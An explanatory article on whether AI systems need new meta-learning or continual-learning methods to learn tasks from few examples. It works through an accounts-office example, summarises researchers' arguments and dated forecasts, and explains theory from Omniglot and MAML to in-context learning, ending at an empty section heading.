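# Do AI Systems Need New Meta-Learning or Continual-Learning Methods to Learn Tasks from Few Examples?

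## What it means to learn a new task from few examples

Few-shot learning is the ability of a machine-learning system to perform a new task usefully after a small number of examples or trials. Training a neural network from scratch often takes millions of examples, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can learn some new tasks from a handful of examples included in a user's request. This learning is normally lost when the conversation ends, because the model itself has not changed. Some researchers expect that AI systems will need a new learning method to learn a job roughly as a new employee does, while others think better use of existing methods will be enough.

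Suppose a building firm's accounts office starts using an AI assistant. The office has its own rules, which no textbook contains and nobody has fully written down. Clerks charge timber from one supplier to the building site that uses it rather than to the purchasing department, because a tax adviser asked for this after an audit. Any payment above £5,000 needs a second signature, except rent. The office pays for scaffolding hire weekly, although the contract allows monthly payment, because the hire company gives a discount for it. A new human clerk gets some invoices wrong, colleagues send them back, and after a month or two the clerk handles most of the work without asking. The assistant starts with far more general knowledge of bookkeeping than the clerk has, but no knowledge of this office.

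### Where the assistant could store a rule

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights: numbers, from millions to more than a trillion of them, that training sets. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, divide the training into stages. It starts with pretraining, which can take months for a large commercial model. The model receives text from a huge collection, much of it from the web, and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, it raises the sum

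L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are what the model has to go on, and Θ stands for the weights. After trillions of tokens the model has absorbed grammar, facts and a good deal of bookkeeping. It has not absorbed the timber rule, which appeared in none of the text.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Engineers could collect a few thousand of the firm's past invoices, each with the code a clerk gave it, and train the model to produce the same codes. Van Duijn and colleagues say such a run typically takes minutes to hours, and engineers often save effort by adjusting only a small share of the weights. Reinforcement learning uses scores and doesn't need a set of correct answers. The model makes many attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like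 the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that approximates human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

Feedback is information, from people or from the world, about how well an action worked. In an accounts office, some feedback is automatic, because a ledger that does not balance shows that there is an error. But the ledger still balances when a timber invoice is recorded under the wrong site, so somebody has to notice that mistake.

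A weight update is any change to the weights after the main training. The clerk's assistant normally receives none while it works, because developers freeze the weights at release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up information in a separate database.

The context is the text and other input that a model can use while it produces an answer, including the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. In-context learning means doing a task better because of examples or experience in the context, while the model's weights stay the same. For example, the office manager might paste in five corrected timber invoices, and the assistant then codes the sixth correctly. This is quick and doesn't require an engineer. But as van Duijn and colleagues point out, everything learned this way is lost after each call to the model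 unless the surrounding software puts it into the next prompt. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

Contexts also have a maximum length. The longest now hold a million tokens or more, but a year of the firm's invoices, emails and corrections could easily exceed that. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the maximum is still a hard limit, and that well before reaching it, models use material unevenly depending on where it appears in the context.

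One remedy is compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the model can keep working. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers it to developers for long conversations. *Compaction*, a page of software documentation from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes one version. A model writes a short summary of the conversation, and the software replaces the conversation with that summary but keeps the original instructions. When the context fills up again, the next summary builds on the last. Hou and colleagues warn that a summary can keep a result and lose the reason for it, after which a later step may undo a hard-won improvement. In the accounts office, the summary might keep "charge this supplier's timber to the site" but leave out the tax adviser's request. The assistant could then mistake the rule for an old error and remove it.

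Notes avoid some of this, because they are stored outside the context, in files or a database, and survive the end of a session. The harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, stores and can do, lets the model write notes and later loads the relevant ones back into the context. Some notes record facts, and others are written procedures that developers call skills. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a programming assistant that revises such a skill after feedback, stores it and retrieves it for later jobs, all with a frozen model. The paper also identifies the risk that a repair rule the assistant drew from one kind of bug will appear in the prompt for another kind, where it does not apply. Similarly, the accounts assistant might note that rent needs no second signature, file this under "regular payments", and then send the scaffolding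 payment without a second signature. Notes can also go out of date. If the firm changes supplier, the timber rule no longer applies, but the note about it remains until someone or something deletes it.

Hou and colleagues rank weights, notes and context by the effort they take and how reliably they store what a system learns. Weights take the most work to change and give the most stable recall. Notes are easy to write and people can read them, but they help only if the system retrieves them at the right moment. Information in the context is the fastest to use, but it is also the most easily lost.

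### Speed and retention

Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If the clerk codes timber invoices reliably after three corrections and the assistant after forty, the clerk is more sample-efficient at that task. This comparison leaves out what each had already learned. A clerk who came from another building firm might need only one correction, and the assistant's forty corrections don't include the trillions of tokens in its pretraining.

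Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. An inner loop learns a single task from its examples, while an outer loop runs across all the tasks and adjusts how the inner loop learns, for instance by finding better starting weights. Engineers could meta-train the assistant on the books of five hundred firms, each with its own rules, and measure how well it does at each firm after seeing only a few invoices. The aim would be for the assistant to learn a new firm's rules quickly.

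Researchers disagree about what counts as meta-learning, and this affects what "new meta-learning methods" can mean. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) reserves the term for systems designed to adapt quickly, and distinguishes it from in-context learning, which arises from pretraining without being designed. Van Duijn and colleagues count both in-context learning and the ordinary sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning as meta-learning. By their definition, every current chatbot is already a product of meta-learning, and the dispute is only over whether it needs a further or better kind.

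Continual learning is improving over a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI assistants, writes it as an update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the weights, s for what the harness stores outside them, such as notes and skills, and e for the latest experience, such as a batch of returned invoices. U is the procedure that uses this experience to update the system. The formula doesn't require the weights to change. If the model is frozen, θ stays constant and everything learned is stored in s.

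A stored note counts as learning only if it affects what the system later does, however. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists four hurdles: the information has to survive, the system has to find it, the system has to use it, and the use has to change the outcome. The paper proposes comparing a system that has its accumulated memory with an identical copy whose memory has been wiped. The learning gain is the first system's performance minus the second's. If the accounts assistant codes 90 out of 100 invoices correctly with its notes and 70 without them, the learning gain from its months in the office is 20 percentage points, and the other 70 come from the underlying model.

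A system can have either speed or retention without the other. An assistant might master the timber rule from five examples in the morning but need to see them again the next day. Another, which engineers fine-tune every few months on thousands of old invoices, learns slowly but retains what it learns. Retention doesn't require weight updates. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) describes a classifier that its designers meta-train and then freeze. As new categories arrive, the system saves a few labelled examples of each to a file, which it places in its context whenever it classifies something. Meta-training lets it learn quickly, and the growing file serves as its memory. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose using context and stored memories for rapid adaptation, with occasional weight updates to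 consolidate what has accumulated. They take this division from the human brain, where the hippocampus records episodes quickly and the cortex learns general patterns slowly.

Updating a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites earlier abilities. The model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that makes it better at coding timber invoices may make it worse at handling sales tax. Researchers described the effect in small neural networks in 1989. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the field's history, argues that larger models and extensive pretraining have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

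### Three questions about the accounts assistant

Learning a new task can mean learning it within one session. For the accounts assistant, a few corrected invoices in the morning would lead to correct work in the afternoon. This can happen without any change to the weights or the notes file, since the context alone can hold the information the assistant needs.

A system that learns a task should be able to keep what it learned and build on it. It should still apply the timber rule in spring, and stop applying it when the firm changes supplier. Building on the rule takes more than remembering it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who, having learned hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster and may come to understand the earlier ones better. Similarly, a clerk who understands why the tax adviser cares about timber will probably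 guess the rule for bricks, while an assistant that has only an accurate note about timber may have no basis for guessing it.

Can it do both without engineers building a training pipeline for each task? That would involve collecting examples, deciding how to score attempts, running the training and checking that nothing broke. A large bank might pay for this, but a building firm with four clerks will not, and most jobs have local rules of this kind. *Continual Learning Exam* grades systems by how much of the work people do for them. At the lowest tier, fixed rules determine which experience a system learns from and how it updates. At the second, the system makes those decisions itself within a familiar family of tasks. At the third, it carries its way of learning into unfamiliar fields without people designing a new procedure for each, as a clerk routinely does when moving from invoices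 to payroll.

### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

People who say that AI needs a breakthrough before it can learn on the job may mean any of three things. One is a new learning algorithm, a different procedure for changing a system based on its experience. Downes (2026) comments on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a language model that adjusts its own weights, whereas the weights of ordinary models stay frozen after training. He thinks this work could come to count as a major turning point.

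Others mean a new architecture, a different internal structure for the model. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a model as a stack of levels that learn at different rates, with pretraining as the slowest, so that training and use are no longer separate phases. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* raises the similar possibility that the sharp line between what a model learns in context and what its weights store is artificial, that animals have no such line, and that cumulative learning may require removing it.

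"Breakthrough" can also mean improving how engineers use context, notes and existing training until the result works. *When Memories Get Good*, another LessWrong essay, treats this as the default path and expects it to need no theoretical advance, because newer models already make better use of notes and long contexts. Existing training can also move material from the context into the weights. In context distillation, engineers train a model to answer without a document as it would with the document in its context. The obstacles to combining such methods may be largely practical, such as the expense of updating weights often or differently for each customer.

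It is disputed whether this kind of engineering counts as learning. Hou and colleagues hold that it serves part of the purpose of continual learning but usually leaves a person to do the revising. If the office manager writes the rule about timber into the assistant's instructions, the manager has done the learning. But that objection mostly no longer applies if the assistant writes the rule itself after a clerk returns an invoice and applies it correctly from then on, even though its weights have not changed.

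Whether AI needs a breakthrough therefore depends on which meaning of the word is intended. If an assistant mastered the work of the accounts office by keeping good notes, that would show the job requires no new algorithm or architecture. Someone who uses "breakthrough" for advances in engineering could still say that the same assistant was one.

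## Researchers' arguments and predictions

By mid-2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy up its automatic transcripts and pick out clips worth posting. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rated the models five out of ten at such tasks and said he still paid people to do them because his editors, unlike the models, kept improving. Much of the later debate about learning on the job starts from this essay.

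### Patel on training loops

Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing notes on what went wrong for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. The notes improve, but no student learns to play. Patel says models do pick up his writing style within a session once he has rewritten several paragraphs of an essay himself, but he doubts that a written summary could carry this over to the next session.

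Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objected that the training would have to suit the way this laboratory prepares its slides and would cover only one small part of the biologist's job. The laboratory would need another pipeline for each additional part.

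He concludes that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training loop for each piece of their job. This conclusion depends on the claims that jobs consist largely of small tasks that differ between workplaces and from day to day, that models can't durably learn such tasks from a colleague's remarks or their own mistakes, and that the training pipelines would cost more than they save.

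Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, rejects the claim about cost. He told Patel that even if AI made no further progress, companies could collect data on white-collar tasks easily enough to automate them within five years. Patel estimates that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that a training loop need not be fundamentally different from how people learn. A person at work notices that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague says so, and adjusts. Reinforcement learning could use the same signals. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He thinks that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve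 Patel's podcasting problems, and that no company has yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. If an AI system could build and run the training itself, the cost in Patel's argument would mostly disappear. Patel had considered this and thought it sounded very hard, especially across different kinds of work and feedback.

A reader who replied to the December essay accepts that models might need a thousand times more data than a person to get good at something. But the reader argues that tens of thousands of copies could collect that data at once, so together they could still learn a new job faster than a person. The reader admits that this fails for skills nobody can practise thousands of times, such as winning a war. The argument also fits the macrophage example badly, because only one laboratory prepares its slides that way.

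### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, argues that the deeper cause is how poorly models generalise. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that they do so "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they carry over less of what they learn to new situations. As evidence, he says that models perform worse in use than their scores on hard tests suggest. For example, a model may fix one bug but introduce a second, then bring back the first when the user points out the second.

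Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks AI companies train models like the first student and choose the training tasks partly with published tests in mind.

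Sutskever infers that people have a better learning method than AI models do, and that researchers can find it. One reply is that people learn quickly because evolution prepared the brain, much as pretraining prepares a model. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, but he argues that mathematics and programming, which people also learn reliably, are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

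Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the comparison. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, so its need for trillions of words doesn't show that a pretrained model learns slowly. Sutskever says he has opinions about the better method but declined to describe them, because companies no longer discuss all such ideas freely. Outsiders can therefore assess only his argument that the method exists.

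### Sutton and Javed on a world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed explain what they call the big world hypothesis in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Training Data. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be approximate, and the most useful approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. When the agent moves to a new part, it has to learn again, however much it learned before.

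They don't think synthetic data or simulation removes this need. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Experts would have to work out what the drone needs to know before anyone could generate suitable training data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't have to wait for them. One interviewer objected that self-driving car companies train largely in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations against the real world, and asked whether the only problems worth solving are those that justify a large team of engineers. Patel makes much the same point about the laboratory slides.

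The hypothesis implies that an agent must keep learning, but not that its weights must change, since an assistant with frozen weights can also make notes about new surroundings. To show that weights must change, Javed needs the further claim that some learning has to replace foundations that context can't reach. He cites people who lose proprioception, the sense of their own body's position. They can't walk at first, but relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* offers a possible reason why context might not be enough, which is that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while weight changes could create new ones. But the essay also points out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and that good enough notes and retrieval might similarly serve every practical purpose.

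Javed says that what is missing is an algorithm. Updating a whole model on a single example causes catastrophic forgetting. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, avoids this by pooling data from many users and updating its models in batches. Javed counts this as continual learning, but finds it a very inefficient way for one user to teach a model something specific. Sutton's cure starts with the size of each change. When a model learns from an example, each weight wᵢ moves by

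Δwᵢ = −αᵢ · ∂E/∂wᵢ

where E is the error on the example and αᵢ is the step size. Sutton wants the system to meta-learn a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights barely move and only the relevant ones change much. The system would also keep adding new units with random weights, because networks can lose their ability to learn over time. Javed doesn't think engineers could add all this to an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, which makes this the clearest proposal for a new meta-learning method in the debate.

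### Amodei and Douglas on existing methods

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that AI could transform the economy without learning on the job as people do. He argues that pretraining and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks give a model broad skills, and that the context supplies what is specific to the job. A million-token context holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. Amodei describes learning within the context as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of human learning on the job. He thinks these methods may be enough to produce "a country of geniuses in a data center", and is more confident that they can generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

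His main example is programming. A new engineer may take six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel answers that software is a special case, because the code is a written record of what a programmer needs to know, and he doubts that many other jobs have such a record. In the imaginary accounts office, nobody had fully written down the rules. Amodei expects a model to gather the missing information for itself. Once models can operate computers reliably, a video-editing model could study past edits, read viewers' online comments and question the staff.

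Patel also asked why AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He had argued in December that if models will soon learn on the job, this work is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. Amodei replied that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise, and Amodei expects broad reinforcement learning to have the same effect. Sutskever thinks that models trained in similar ways fail to generalise. Researchers can test this disagreement by training a model on some tasks and measuring how quickly it learns unrelated ones.

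Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher, made the bolder prediction that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) reports that he said it on the No Priors podcast. Neither source gives his reasons. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued for a similar view. He said that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning, so researchers don't need to look for a special algorithm.

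### Positions in between

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Andrew Lampinen argues that the field long concentrated on the wrong problems. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use sharply different material, and training in stages wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the abilities from the one before. Lampinen thinks models keep these abilities partly because of their size, since the weight changes for different tasks interfere with each other less in wider networks. Transformer, by contrast, describes catastrophic forgetting as just as inevitable in large models as in small ones. Javed's warning about single examples also seems to conflict with Lampinen's view, but Lampinen's evidence comes mostly from training on large datasets, while Javed wants a model to learn from one user's experience as it arrives.

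According to Lampinen, models are weakest at building on earlier learning. They have trained on so many tasks that one might expect them to learn a new field faster than they do. He leaves open whether notes, retrieval and context distillation together would be enough, since a model can't read unlimited notes or train on every conversation. He doubts that every goal requires continual learning, since a model may find new results in a field of mathematics even if a human mathematician would learn it more efficiently.

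Dorovatas and 23 colleagues, whose proposal came out of a seminar in October 2025, would combine context and stored memories with occasional weight updates because they think neither approach is enough alone. Long contexts and frequent weight updates both take a lot of computation, and the updates also need careful tuning. The system would train during quiet periods by replaying its memories, and could then compress or delete some of them. Under this design, the accounts assistant would at first keep the timber rule in its notes. Later, training on a year of corrections might help it guess the rule for bricks. The paper reports no experiments, and how the system should decide what to store and when to train remains an open problem.

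### Inside knowledge and commercial interests

Researchers at AI companies see results that nobody else can, so their confidence deserves some weight. In August 2025, for example, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. But outsiders can't check unpublished evidence. Impressions from daily use are also unreliable. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI although their output had fallen by about 20%. Amodei answered that the gains at Anthropic were unmistakable, and estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%.

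People on both sides have money at stake. Amodei and Douglas work for a company that sells models trained by existing methods. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion to do something different, and Sutton and Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. Their interview was on the podcast of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, and Sutton mentioned in it that he had talked to the hosts that day about investing.

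Patel's interests are more mixed. Labelbox, which sells the kind of training environments he criticises, was a sponsor of his interviews with Sutskever and Amodei. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also recommends a sponsor's AI agent, which his team uses to match his editing notes to moments in a recording.

Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei concedes that models need far more data than people do, and that he can't fully explain why. Bing Liu told Transformer that Nested Learning, the celebrated design with several speeds of learning, was not a breakthrough and probably just made models forget a little less. Liu wrote a textbook on continual learning, so he might be expected to welcome an advance in the field.

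### Dated forecasts

Only some of the predictions come with a clear test. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's June essay by predicting an earlier date for the same milestone. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, predicts gradual gains from notes and long contexts. *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* is a small prediction market, where people bet on the answer.

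| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2028 | AI does a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing up receipts and invoices |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person; after six months, an AI video editor knows his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would |
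| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 | The same learning on the job |
| Prediction market, September 2025 | 40% before 2027 | A major conceptual advance, beyond more scaling, that helps general language models learn from context |
| Patel, December 2025 | During 2026 | A company releases something it calls continual learning, and it is real progress |
| Patel, December 2025 | Possibly another 5 to 10 years | Continual learning at human level |
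| Douglas, by early 2026 | During 2026 | A "satisfying" solution, with no stated test |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Good chance" within one or two years | A single model learns on the job |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Roughly even odds within one to three years | Patel has no preference between a human and an AI editor who have each worked with him for six months |
| *Prosaic Continual Learning* | Over 2026 and 2027 | Notes and long contexts become "quite useful", with no stated threshold |

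Douglas's prediction and the prediction market may appear to be about the same event, but they could resolve differently. If notes and long contexts improved enough to satisfy users, Douglas could claim success, but the market's rules would exclude a gain that came only from scaling. Douglas's deadline is less than a month away, and Patel, at least, doesn't think models have learned to learn as people do.

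Patel has changed his mind about the timing, however. In August, he discussed the consequences of models that learn from use, including for safety rules that assume training ends before release, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026). On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away.

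His new reason is that AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and would then make a great deal of progress in a single year. In December 2025 he had thought it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build it. Kokotajlo had taken the opposite view in his reply to the June essay, expecting automated research to bring forward advances that would otherwise arrive around 2032.

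On 24 November, Patel (2026) repeated in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. So in his view AI may still need a new way of learning, but AI systems may help to find it.

Kokotajlo has also moved his forecast earlier. In June 2025 his median date for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, was 2028. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, the other guest in that debate, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. Playing those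 games would partly test few-example learning, as ARC-AGI-3 does with unfamiliar games, if the AI had not trained on the Steam games beforehand.

Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will speed up research but does not expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature". In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he predicted in October that models would be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, which would make experiments much easier. He expects good ideas to become more valuable as AI takes over carrying them out.

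## Theory: how pretraining can produce a few-example learner

Amodei expects broad training to make models learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, while Sutskever thinks it hasn't done so. Years before ChatGPT's release, researchers studied this question on a small scale by training networks on many small tasks and measuring how well they did on a new one after a few examples.

### Learning a letter from one example

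Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In its main test, a learner sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 drawings by someone else, all from one alphabet. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) report that people got at most 4.5% of these trials wrong. An ordinary image-recognition network got 13.5% wrong.

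In meta-learning, engineers generate thousands of small one-example tests from a set of background alphabets and train the network to do well on such tests in general. How well this works depends heavily on the number of alphabets. When Lake and his co-authors retrained a prototypical network, a leading meta-learner, on 30 alphabets, its error rate was 13.7%. Adding rotated copies of the characters, which made the training set four times larger, cut this to 6.0%. With only five alphabets, the error rate was about 30%. A program with built-in knowledge of how people form characters from pen strokes had an error rate of about 4% with the same five.

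Many published scores look better because they come from an easier test, which mixes characters from different alphabets. The prototypical network got only 4.0% wrong on that version, and *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most research on Omniglot classification uses it. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes deep networks as close to optimal at one-shot classification by then, but reserves the term "true" one-shot learning for a system that starts as a blank slate. People would fail that standard too because, as Lake and colleagues point out, they never learn characters from scratch. The number of examples a learner needs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it practised beforehand.

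### MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced one of the best-known meta-learning methods, usually called MAML. It looks for starting weights from which ordinary training can learn a new task in one or a few steps. For an assistant that has to learn the books of different firms, it would work like this:

1. Start with weights θ, which are random at first, and pick a few firms.
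2. For each firm i, measure the model's error Lᵢ on a handful of invoices and take one ordinary training step. This gives temporary weights θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where α is the size of the step and ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which the error rises fastest.
3. Test the temporary weights on other invoices from the same firm.
4. Adjust θ so that the errors in step 3 would have been smaller. Then throw the temporary weights away and repeat with other firms.

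The objective is to choose the θ that minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢᵗᵉˢᵗ(θ − α∇Lᵢᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ(θ))

where "train" refers to the handful of invoices in step 2 and "test" to those in step 3. Because θ appears inside the training step, an exact calculation needs second derivatives, which are expensive. Finn and her co-authors found that leaving them out made the calculation about a third faster and cost almost no accuracy. On a test with photographs, where the model chose among five categories after one example of each, accuracy was 48.1% without them and 48.7% with them.

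Their simplest experiment shows how MAML differs from ordinary pretraining. Each task was to reproduce a sine wave, with its own height and starting point, from a few points on it. A network trained on all the waves together had been given contradictory answers for the same input, and it adapted badly to a new wave. The MAML network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it predicted the other half correctly, because it had learned the shape the waves shared. On Omniglot, Finn and colleagues reported 95.8% accuracy among 20 characters after one example of each, but they ignored alphabets when dividing up the characters, so this result isn't comparable with the harder test.

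MAML still needs engineers to assemble a family of related tasks. Language models became few-example learners without anyone doing this on purpose.

### Next-word prediction as meta-learning

In another form of meta-learning, the weights stay fixed while the system learns a task. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to train such a system. Engineers pick a task at random, generate a sequence of data from it, and train a network to predict each item from the ones before it. They then clear the network's memory and repeat the process with another task. The network gets no label for the task, so it can predict the later items well only by inferring the task from the earlier ones.

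Pretraining on text has much the same structure. Each document, whether a recipe, a court judgment or a list of football results, follows its own conventions. A model will predict the rest of a document better if it can infer the kind of document from the first few lines. Pretraining therefore favours weights that make this inference, even though the model is trained only to predict the next token.

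Probability theory gives the best possible predictor for such a mixture of tasks. If τ stands for a task and x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ for the items so far, then

P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) = Σ_τ P(xₙ | τ, x₁…xₙ₋₁) · P(τ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The predictor asks what each possible task would produce next, and weights the answers by how probable each task now looks. Bayes' rule supplies those weights:

P(τ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) ∝ P(x₁…xₙ₋₁ | τ) · P(τ)

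The prior P(τ) is how common the task τ was in training, and the other factor measures how well the task explains the items so far. This predictor has a lower average loss on the training mixture than any other, so training that keeps lowering the loss moves a network towards it.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips, each sequence from a coin with its own random bias. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives another head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). This probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 4/5 if the first three flips are heads. A network that has learned to predict this way will estimate a new coin's bias from its flips, with its weights frozen.

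Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Biographies in its training data often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The prompt is odd because no biography goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The paper proved that, in a simplified model of language, a predictor still settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided each example adds more evidence about the concept than the odd format takes away.

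### Learning steps inside a network with fixed weights

The formula describes what an ideal predictor would output, but not how a network computes it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Take a simple model that predicts y = Wx, and train it for one step on N examples. Its prediction for a new input x changes by

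−(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

where η is the step size. Each example contributes its current error, Wxᵢ − yᵢ, multiplied by xᵢ · x, a measure of how similar its input is to the new one. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, does a very similar calculation. It compares the current item with each earlier item in the context and adds up contributions weighted by the match. Von Oswald and his co-authors found weights that make one simplified attention layer produce exactly the result of a training step. They then trained such a layer on random problems of this kind, and it arrived at practically the same solution by itself. In their account, pretraining plays the part of MAML's outer loop, and reading the prompt plays the part of the inner one.

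Others dispute how well gradient descent explains in-context learning. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a more powerful method than plain gradient descent, one that also accounts for curvature. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the existence of weights that implement gradient descent doesn't show that real language models have them. In the proposed construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices would be zero, which is far from true of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B. A training step on a batch of examples also gives the same result whatever their order, while language models often answer differently when the examples in the prompt are reordered. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves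 expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process.

A weaker claim holds more widely. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a transformer block with a prompt in its context gives the same output as a block without the prompt but with slightly different weights. Let a be the output of the attention layer without the prompt, a′ its output with the prompt, and W the weight matrix that comes next. Then

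Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The change ΔW is a matrix built from one column and one row of numbers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to blocks deeper in the network.

This partly supports Lampinen's suggestion that the sharp distinction between context and weights is artificial. But the identity holds for any prompt that changes the output, including one from which the model learns nothing useful. ΔW also depends on both the question and the prompt, and it lasts only while the prompt is present. Making such a change permanent is a separate problem, and some researchers approach it by training models to generate their own weight updates.

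### Training data that lead to in-context learning

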